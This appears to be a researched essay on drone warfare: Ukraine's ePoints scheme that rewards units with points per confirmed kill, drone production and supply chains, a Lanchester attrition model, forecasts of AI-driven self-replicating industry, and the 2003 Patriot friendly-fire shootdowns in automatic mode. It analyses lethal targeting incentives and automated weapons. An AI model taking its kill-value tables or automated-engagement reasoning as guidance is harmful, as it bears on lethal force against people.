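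4. That person confirms the order and names the district for delivery. The unit and the manufacturer settle the exact place between themselves.
5. The order passes to DOT-Chain Defence, a platform run by the Defence Procurement Agency. The manufacturer delivers straight to the unit, on average within ten days of the order, and both sign a digital delivery note.
6. The supplier, the unit's commander and the agency sign an acceptance certificate, and the state pays the supplier.

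People sign at more points in this process than they did under PACE, and the buyer has good reason to care about quality because the buyer will be using the drone. However, an official no longer decides which unit deserves the equipment, because the table of point values determines that.

The government classifies the full table, but officials and journalists have made much of it public. Hrytseniuk gave Petrov the values for tanks and casualties, published in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* gives separate values for killing and wounding. Mills's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* gives the figure for rocket launchers, and the Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* gives those for drone operators and prisoners.

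| Confirmed result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 |
| Immobilising a tank | 20 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Destroying a mobile rocket launcher | up to 50 |
| Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone | 120 |

In November 2026, the state news agency Ukrinform (2026) reported in *National Guard has accumulated over 1.7 million points on Brave1 Market* that those points were worth $195 million, or about $115 each. Suppose a pilot kills an infantryman and a surveillance drone films the body. Once the reviewers accept both videos, the unit has 12 points, worth about $1,380. If a small attack drone costs $500 (an assumed price, since catalogue prices vary), the unit can order two, which should arrive in about ten days, and keep three points. Destroying a tank would have earned enough points for nine of these drones.

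At that price, a unit that needs three drones to kill one soldier cannot replace them all with the points it earns, so it ends up with fewer drones unless it gets others from elsewhere.

The unit's choice also determines which manufacturer receives public money. Hrytseniuk said units have used points to order about 5 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment a month since spring 2026. Delo.ua's *Military orders $1 billion of weapons in Brave1 Market's first year* put the marketplace's first-year total at $1 billion and about 500,000 items. Delo.ua separately reported that since August units have also been able to request drones built for a particular task, specifying the radio link, camera and payload weight. Units earn no points when a firm's drones miss or lose their signal, so that firm can expect fewer orders.

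### Who sets the values and who checks the videos

Cabinet ministers agree the point values, and changing them can require amending a cabinet resolution. The latest amendment, which Bondarenko reported in December 2026 for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, gives air-defence teams five times as many points for shooting down Russia's new jet-powered attack drones as for ordinary propeller-driven ones. Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted the scheme as digital minister and now heads the defence ministry, described setting the values as "pretty much emotionless", according to the Guardian report.

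The points system is an unusual form of political control. Pilots still decide on each attack, and nobody orders them to attack one kind of target before another, but the government can shift thousands of their decisions by changing how many points a target earns. In autumn 2025 it doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier from six to 12. Destroying a tank earns 40, so after the change a unit interested only in points should prefer a tank to an infantryman as long as the tank takes less than about 3.3 times the effort. Before the change, the threshold was nearly seven times the effort, assuming a tank already earned 40 points.

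Ukraine's count of Russian soldiers hit has risen since then. It was more than 35,200 in April 2026 and a record of more than 51,000 in November, according to Ukrinform. These figures do not show that the points caused the rise. The Washington Post also cites Russia's mass assaults on Ukrainian positions, and losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less foliage to hide in. In Hrytseniuk's account, Ukraine changed the point values because Russia had pulled its vehicles back out of reach and begun infiltrating small groups of infantry. The new values could still have contributed to the rise, since a government may respond to a change on the battlefield and then reinforce it.

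The totals are also uncertain. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to fight. Requiring two videos makes it harder to invent a hit, and checking every claim is far stricter than the Defense Logistics Agency's monthly samples. But Brave1 came up with the scheme, runs the catalogue, shares responsibility for verification and helps to draft the regulations. By contrast, the Pentagon's inspector general worked outside the agency whose software it audited. An equivalent check on ePoints would need someone outside Brave1 and the two ministries to review a random sample of the videos, including rejected ones.

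Such a reviewer might also consider whether the attack was lawful. In April 2026 the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit, submitted a pair of videos of an attack on a Russian soldier. In the first, the soldier is in a field and notices the drone at the last moment. He throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The second video shows his body. The law of war protects a soldier who clearly surrenders and does not try to escape, and a few seconds of film may not show whether this man was surrendering or panicking. The ministry's published steps require evidence of the hit but mention no check on lawfulness.

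Lawyers disagree about how the points affect soldiers' conduct. *Ready Soldier One*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the scheme shows how complying with the law can also make an army more effective. The reward for taking prisoners supports this, because capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one. Ukraine needs Russian prisoners to exchange for its own, but the reward also gives pilots some reason to accept a surrender. The institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) raises the concern that game-like rewards dull soldiers to killing, and quotes a Ukrainian prosecutor who wants them to come home "as human beings, not as killing machines". It also considers whether the rewards conflict with an old prohibition on outlawry, which covers putting a price on an enemy's head.

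Ukraine's rewards at least go to units and buy only equipment, so pilots gain no money for themselves. Russia pays cash bounties, such as $2,400 for destroying a helicopter, according to *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025), a New York Times article. Still, a Ukrainian unit that is short of drones may want them more than money.

### What the points leave out

The sharpest criticism of ePoints from inside the Ukrainian forces is about military results. Babel's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* reports that the commander Ryan O'Leary said the system had given units "false incentives" to hit infantry at the line of contact instead of destroying equipment, drone launch sites and supply routes 20 to 40 kilometres behind it. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the problem was a lack of resources. The newsletter Events in Ukraine found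 many Ukrainian military sources that made the same complaint about strategically meaningless attacks on infantry.

O'Leary and Brovdi could both be right. Longer-range drones cost more, and a unit without them cannot hit a target 40 kilometres away, however many points it would earn. But a unit saving up for them earns points fastest by hitting the infantry in front of it.

The ministry has since adjusted the values in ways that partly meet the criticism. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports that it planned a multiplier based on the distance of the hit. By June 2026 the points were pushing units towards harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front, an analyst named Stepanenko says in *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026). The government could correct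 course within months, which is a real advantage of guiding units with a list of values, but it is harder to know which value is wrong. A destroyed truck counts the same whether it carried bread or a Russian brigade's only spare radio, unless a reviewer can tell the difference from the video.

Some useful work produces no video to upload, such as when a platoon holds a trench for a month and deters any attack. The government has kept widening the list of activities that earn points to cover such gaps. Besides the robots' supply runs, it has added reconnaissance, minelaying, evacuation, snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* also introduces a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems. Each addition helps the units that do that work, but also gives every unit a new reason to film what it does.

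The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Social engineering and warfare* counts this documentation as one of the scheme's strengths, because it gives the armed forces current intelligence and useful data for planning supplies. It also credits the market with tackling the old problem of getting the right equipment to the right soldiers, since pilots know better than officials in Kyiv which cameras work in fog.

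About 95% of drone units had joined the points system by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Rewards are more concentrated. Of the 914,101 points awarded in May, the Security Service's special operations centre earned 101,074 and Brovdi's old brigade, known as Madyar's Birds, earned 66,718. These two units took 18% of the total, although more than 400 teams were already competing the previous autumn. They may well have been the country's two best users of drones, but their scores also gave them the most points to spend on new drones, which they could use to earn more points.

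Fedorov defends this, saying that units "receive resources based on results". There is a good case for it in a war of attrition, because a drone does more damage with a crew that hits its targets than in a store-room. Hrytseniuk adds that the rankings let the ministry study what the best units do and work on improving the weaker ones. Events in Ukraine cites military analysts who fear that the scheme makes the army unequal and leaves weak units that collapse under pressure. An attacker can look for the weakest stretch of a front, so a few excellent brigades do not make up for a poor one next to them. Some infantry units have set up their own drone teams to earn equipment, which may strengthen them or take soldiers away from the trenches.

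Whether a low-scoring unit goes short depends on what it gets without points. The ministry's guide describes equipment bought with points as a supplement to central supply, so no unit should have to rely on its score. The scheme's money also may not have come out of other units' share at first. In September 2025 the government added about 2 billion hryvnias of unspent tax revenue, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*. But orders now use more than twice that sum every month, and this money could otherwise buy drones for units according to need. The ministry could offset the effect by sending more of its central supplies to units that hold long or dangerous stretches of front and earn few points, but a person would have to judge which units need them, because a unit's score doesn't show this.

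## Drone factories and the military balance

The points system distributes Ukraine's drones, but the supply depends on factories, imported parts and funding for both. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine now makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). His plan at the end of 2023 was for about one million.

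### Counting drones

Most of these are FPV drones. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million of them in 2026, not counting bombers, winged drones or interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia planned to make 7.3 million this year.

If both figures are right, the two countries are building about 16 million FPV drones in 2026. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world made about 16 million drones of every kind in 2025. It put FPV output at only a little over 2 million a year. The FPV estimate may be too low, but governments at war also have reasons to exaggerate their own production and, when they want help from allies, the enemy's.

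There are far fewer long-range drones, which attack refineries, power stations and cities far behind the front. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) quotes Zelensky saying in August that Ukraine averaged 300 a day and needed 1,000. It is unclear whether he meant drones built or launched. The French analyst Clément Molin counted 237 launches a day in a review published in April, so the numbers built and launched may be close.

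Ukraine's military intelligence told NV that Russia makes about 10,000 such drones a month, or roughly 330 a day (*Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). In January, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had warned that Russia planned to make 1,000 a day (Lytvyn, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026). By October, Russia had apparently reached about a third of that rate.

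American purchases are much smaller. The Pentagon chooses suppliers for its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance program through competitions called Gauntlets. In June 2026 it announced that 30,000 drones were on their way, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second Gauntlet. At the rate Zelensky gave, Ukraine's factories would need a little over three days to make all 90,000.

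| Country | Kind of drone | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | All kinds | 10 million a year | President Zelensky |
| Ukraine | FPV | 8–9 million in 2026 | Yehor Firsov |
| Ukraine | Long-range | 300 a day (built or launched) | President Zelensky |
| Russia | FPV | 7.3 million planned for 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russia | Long-range | 10,000 a month | Ukrainian military intelligence |
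| United States | Small drones | 30,000 bought, about 60,000 more planned | The Pentagon |

China publishes no comparable figure for its armed forces, but it may matter more than any country in the table because Chinese companies make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts in other countries' military drones.

Reported growth in drone deliveries does not necessarily mean that production has grown. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many. Although the headline refers to production, these figures cover one agency's purchases. They would rise even with flat production if the agency took over purchases that volunteers or individual brigades used to make. Russia's defence ministry says its drone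 deliveries have more than doubled since 2025, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026).

### Mostly by hand

A small drone can be built without much of a factory. Machines cut the carbon-fibre frame and place chips on the circuit boards, but a worker usually bolts on the motors, solders the wires, loads the software and tests the result. Denain and Rivière found that first-person-view (FPV) drone production grew out of artisan workshops with no traditional factory infrastructure. There are few good figures for the share of the work that machines do.

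Hand assembly suits this war because a company can train people quickly and spread them among many buildings, so that one missile cannot stop production. The company can also change the radio or camera as soon as the enemy learns to jam the old one, whereas an automated line is most worthwhile when the design stays the same.

Larger machines need real factories. In January 2025, the American weapons company Anduril announced that it would build a plant in Ohio called Arsenal-1, with about five million square feet of floor space, to make tens of thousands of military systems a year. Even 50,000 a year would equal less than two days of Ukraine's claimed output, though counting units understates Anduril's production because its products include uncrewed jet aircraft. The company also promised about 4,000 jobs, so the plant will depend on many workers to make autonomous weapons.

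Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a large factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

### One drone, part by part

A typical FPV drone has four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards. Each motor contains a ring of small, strong magnets, commonly 14, which makes 56 per drone. At Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year, Ukrainian production would need 560 million magnets annually.

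The world makes far more cameras and batteries than 10 million drones would need. Denain and Rivière put camera production at about 7 billion a year, so 10 million drones with one camera each would use about one in 700. If each drone carries 0.2 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity (an assumed figure, since sizes vary), 10 million of them would use a thousandth of the world's annual battery output. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to be the first parts to limit drone production.

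A supplier's government can block the sale of parts to a drone factory, and the factory can build only as many drones as its scarcest part allows. If it has motors for 30,000 drones but batteries for 5,000, it can build only 5,000.

China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, including two that help magnets stay strong when hot, and for magnets that contain them. An official in Beijing can therefore slow a production line in Kyiv or Ohio by leaving an application unanswered. A country that makes its own drone motors is still exposed to such delays if it imports the magnets.

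In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone while it looked for new suppliers. Although batteries are widely available, a company that has designed its drone around one supplier's battery needs time to switch to another.

The chip that keeps a drone level is cheap and widely sold. Fewer companies make computers that can recognise targets, and the United States restricts their sale to Russia. Yet Ukrainian investigators found an American one in a drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Export controls seem to work poorly on small parts that traders can buy openly in a third country, and better on items that a factory needs by the million.

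Funders can also stop a production line or fail to start one. Ukraine says it could make 20 million drones a year if its allies paid, according to Novinky's *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci* (2026). But money is probably not the only limit. Powers reports that €15.4 billion of the European Union's 2026 defence support for Ukraine was still unused in October of that year.

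The crudest way for an enemy to stop production is to attack the plants. Ukrainian drones have set Russian oil refineries on fire, and by late August 2026 Russia was making about 80,000 tons of petrol a day against domestic demand of 115,000, according to Reuters figures cited by Militarnyi. Drone workshops are harder to find than refineries, and Ukraine is also moving some production out of Russia's reach. In November it agreed with Britain to jointly produce Ukrainian medium- and long-range strike drones there, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони middle strike та deep strike вироблятимуть у Британії* (2026).

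### A stockpile against a factory

A simple model of attrition, with production added, gives a rough estimate of how much a faster factory helps against an enemy who starts with more drones. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the original model during the First World War. In it, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it.

Let A and B be the number of drones on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the number each side builds in a day. Each drone destroys *k* enemy drones a day. Then:

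- daily change in A = *a* − *k*B
- daily change in B = *b* − *k*A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the difference between the two sides, D = A − B:

- daily change in D = *k*D + (*a* − *b*)

The first term means that a lead is self-reinforcing, because the larger side destroys more than it loses. The second term is the advantage in output.

Suppose side A has 1,000 drones and builds 30 a day, side B has 1,400 and builds 10 a day, and each drone destroys one enemy drone every 50 days (*k* = 0.02). On the first day A loses 28 drones (0.02 × 1,400) and builds 30. B loses 20 and builds 10. B's lead therefore shrinks from 400 to 388.

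If we treat time as continuous, D after *t* days is −1,000 + 600*e*^(0.02*t*), which reaches zero after about 26 days. B's number is 1,500 + 200*e*^(−0.02*t*) − 300*e*^(0.02*t*), which reaches zero after about 82 days.

| Day | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 1,030 | 1,300 |
| 26 | 1,120 | 1,110 |
| 50 | 1,390 | 760 |
| 82 | 2,080 | 0 |

A wins because it outproduces B by enough to overcome B's head start. The break-even lead is (*a* − *b*) / *k*, here 20 / 0.02, or 1,000 drones. If B had started with a lead of exactly 1,000, the gap would never have changed, and with a bigger lead B would have won.

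The rule also means that stockpiles matter more, and factories less, when weapons are deadlier. If *k* is 0.06 instead of 0.02, the break-even lead falls to 333. B's lead of 400 exceeds that, so A runs out of drones after about 35 days despite building three times as many. The winner in this example depends on *k*, which nobody knows before a war.

Real drone wars fit the model badly:

- **Targets.** The model has drones fighting only drones, and every drone able to reach every enemy. Most FPV drones attack soldiers, vehicles and guns along one stretch of front.
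- **Reuse.** A drone in the model destroys its target and flies on. An FPV drone usually blows up with its target, so an army loses drones by using them, even against an enemy who never shoots back.
- **Constant deadliness.** Both sides keep changing *k*. Ukraine reported downing 3,500 drones in May 2026, while Russia planned to raise the share of faster, jet-powered ones in its strikes to half, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*.
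- **Safe factories with steady output.** Output changes within months, enemies bomb plants, and allies send drones from abroad.
- **Crews.** The model needs no pilots.

The break-even rule is more useful than the 26- and 82-day figures, which are not forecasts, because it shows how many days of extra output would equal a stockpile. By October 2026 Russia had about 10,000 older, piston-engine attack drones in store, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. That is about one month of production at the rate Ukrainian intelligence gives, so in a war that has lasted years, stopping the factories would matter far more than destroying the stockpile.

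### Who gains from cheap machines

A common claim is that machines help countries short of soldiers. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 men to between two and four, because commanders can watch everything that moves and an FPV drone can hit almost anyone. This lets a smaller army hold more ground. But to use 8.5 million FPV drones a year, or about 23,000 a day, Ukraine needs some 2,300 crews in action every day if each crew flies ten. The shortage moves from riflemen to trained pilots, which adds to the reason jamming already gives armies to let software do more of the flying.

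Another claim is that cheap weapons exhaust expensive defences. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence describes Russia's order for more than 100,000 drones in 2026 as a systematic bet on this. A defender who fires a missile costing several million dollars at a drone costing tens of thousands spends far more than the attacker.

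Defenders have adapted, though, by using cheap interceptor drones. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, says its interceptors cost under $2,000 each and bring down Russian Geran attack drones. Even if only one in three hits, that is less than $6,000 per Geran shot down, much less than a Geran costs. Russia's move to jet-powered drones looks like a response, since slow interceptors cannot catch them. Fratsyvir (2026) reports in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* that Zelensky attributes the $12 billion figure, a budget for 2027, to internal Russian documents. If the figure is right, Russia's low-cost weapons are becoming more expensive.

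The United States is also spending on defence against drones. Of the more than 25,000 systems that the Pentagon sent to its Middle East command in 2026, over 24,000 were for stopping drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon says the package is "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio". The package cost about $782 million, or some $31,000 per system, but that average covers boats and attack drones as well as small defensive devices. Nobody can work out the ratio without knowing how many drones the systems stopped.

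If output matters so much, states with more industry should gain a military advantage. China can build a factory in a third of the time the West needs, and it makes the magnets used in drone motors. But a country can also rely on its backers' industry. Ukraine is much smaller than Russia but claims to build at least as many FPV drones, using European money, imported parts and soon British factories. Such support depends on the backers' consent and gives them some say over how the country fights.

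The most serious claim is that leaders will start wars more readily when fewer of their own people die in them. The claim has some merit, because voters are much more likely to turn against a war over deaths than over destroyed machines. But the largest drone war so far has still caused many casualties, as Ukraine's monthly counts of Russian casualties show.

Uncrewed machines can also make it easier for leaders to show restraint. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided otherwise if a pilot had been killed.

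The Lanchester model also suggests that one side's faster production can give the other a reason to attack early. In the version with *k* at 0.06, B wins if it attacks at once. While both sides stay at peace, A's faster factory cuts B's lead by 20 drones a day. After four days the lead is 320, below the break-even of 333, so B has only about three days in which it could start a war and win. Real governments don't have such exact numbers or such short deadlines, but a state with a large arsenal has the same reason to strike early when it sees a rival's factories growing.

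### Factories that build factories

All of this assumes that people build the drones. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has developed the idea of an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human workers, and eventually factories assemble products atom by atom. They make a case that production could double every week, and discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

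*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a slower and better documented estimate. Binder assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. He argues that this AI could also operate robots, since remote work includes controlling things in real time and reasoning about space. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

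To find out how fast such an economy could grow, he uses *input-output tables*, government statistics on what each industry buys from every other.

1. The American tables for 2017 show what 402 industries needed from one another, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list their machines and buildings.
2. Binder replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, which are themselves products that the economy has to make.
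3. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

Physical output would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because an extra factory is useless without workers to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

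Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there are few autonomous robots and not enough tools to build more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Most economists expect nothing of the kind. *AI industrial takeoff, part 1*, from Binder's more technical series, acknowledges that they foresee a few percentage points of growth at best. He replies that they leave out the possibility of manufacturing workers, which is fair if the starting assumption is right. The more specific objections concern things that robots might run short of:

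- **Tasks that machines cannot do.** If people must still do one task in 20, Binder answers, then workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This works only if people can learn the missing task quickly. It would not help much if the task were, say, certifying that a new kind of reactor is safe.
- **Minerals.** Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much dearer ore would change little. Opening a mine takes years, but builders can open many at once.
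- **Energy.** Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would damage the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would grow more slowly at today's production costs, with doubling times closer to two years than one.
- **Regulation.** He thinks rules would slow the build-out but not stop it.

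Binder's calculation gives a speed limit for a fully automated economy but does not predict when one will exist. He says that current AI is not close to what he assumes, and that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Denain and Rivière assume instead that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. They think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could be building 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, but that reaching a billion would be hard. Armies could therefore have ten times as many drones as they do now, even without robots that build other robots.

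If Binder is right, though, the military balance would depend heavily on who started first. An economy that doubles every year and has a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. It would also need no workers to build weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. Binder worries that governments would then depend less on their citizens, as rulers who live off oil revenue already do.

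Who would decide when such production stops? American car plants made military vehicles for years during the Second World War, and Denain and Rivière note that output fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared. A government could end production by cancelling its orders. Ukraine's drone makers today can stop for many more reasons, including a missed payment, a late shipment of magnets or a strike by the workers who solder.

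Most of these constraints would not apply to a self-expanding industry, because Binder's version needs neither human labour nor supplies from the rest of the economy. It would also have customers besides the army, since the same machines can build houses. Its owners would have little reason to stop expanding it, and if a government ordered them to stop, the industry would keep growing in neighbouring countries. The podcast summary for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* lists why competition makes restraint unstable as one of its topics.

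The remaining option is an agreement between governments. Satellites would help inspectors enforce it, because an industry that doubles every year needs visible land, power lines and mines, whereas software can grow unseen inside existing buildings. Responding to a violation would be harder than detecting one. If a country kept its factories at a fixed size and discovered after six months that its rival had kept expanding at that rate, the rival would already be producing about 1.4 times as much, and the gap would widen every week. The country's leaders would have to choose between restarting their own expansion, which would end the agreement, and attacking while they still could.

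## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Armies had an early reason to let air defence systems fire by themselves, because missiles can arrive faster and in larger numbers than people can handle. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American AI policy group, names several US systems that have been able to fire on their own under set conditions for decades, including the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx. Patriot's mistakes are unusually well documented. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his plane.

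### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side watching screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the crew and the computer share the work. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engagement goes roughly like this:

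1. The radar picks up an object, and the computer follows its movement as a *track*.
2. The computer compares the flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The battery also sends a radio query, known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
3. The screen shows a symbol for the result, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars.
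4. The crew adds what it knows from elsewhere and applies the rules of engagement.
5. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

A person is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify an object. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

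The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. People could not control each step of such an engagement in the time available. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, wrote in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that an Iraqi missile could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second, and that crews had a few minutes at most to shoot it down.

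### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, received no answer and fired. The interceptor killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats and included little about Iraq's own weapons or how to recognise false alarms.

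The inquiry found several other causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to match a jet coming in to land, because they covered missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of nearby air traffic.

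The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, probably because it lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning. An encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown. The Patriot battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as another cause, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft's failed IFF. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The crew did decide to fire, but they had little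 information except a symbol and a missing IFF reply, both caused by faulty or badly adjusted equipment.

### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no reported casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. He had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. A pilot can learn from a cockpit warning that a radar has locked on, but not necessarily whose radar it is.

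Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard and call radar planes for help before a Patriot would break its lock on them.

It is less clear what the Patriot crew saw or intended. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was on the loop. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, preserves an account by Riggs, who was there. He recalled that everyone mistook the American missile's explosion for a mortar attack, so the mortar story may be a garbled account of that explosion.

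### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a bombing mission. His route crossed the area near Karbala, where American troops expected missiles with chemical warheads. An American radar plane had identified him as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, but the Patriot system had not matched the radar plane's track of his jet with its own.

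One Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile, and the battalion command post also marked the track as a missile. A second battery then detected a missile apparently heading for its own position. These reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They should probably have been more cautious, because they were using the same kind of equipment, which could make the same mistake at all three sites.

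The officer directing the battle from the command post, the *tactical director*, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director meant this only as preparation. But the launchers had been on standby with the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order was in effect an order to fire, and a launcher fired within seconds. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anybody checked, according to Riggs's unnamed sources.

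Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so the question may be impossible to settle.

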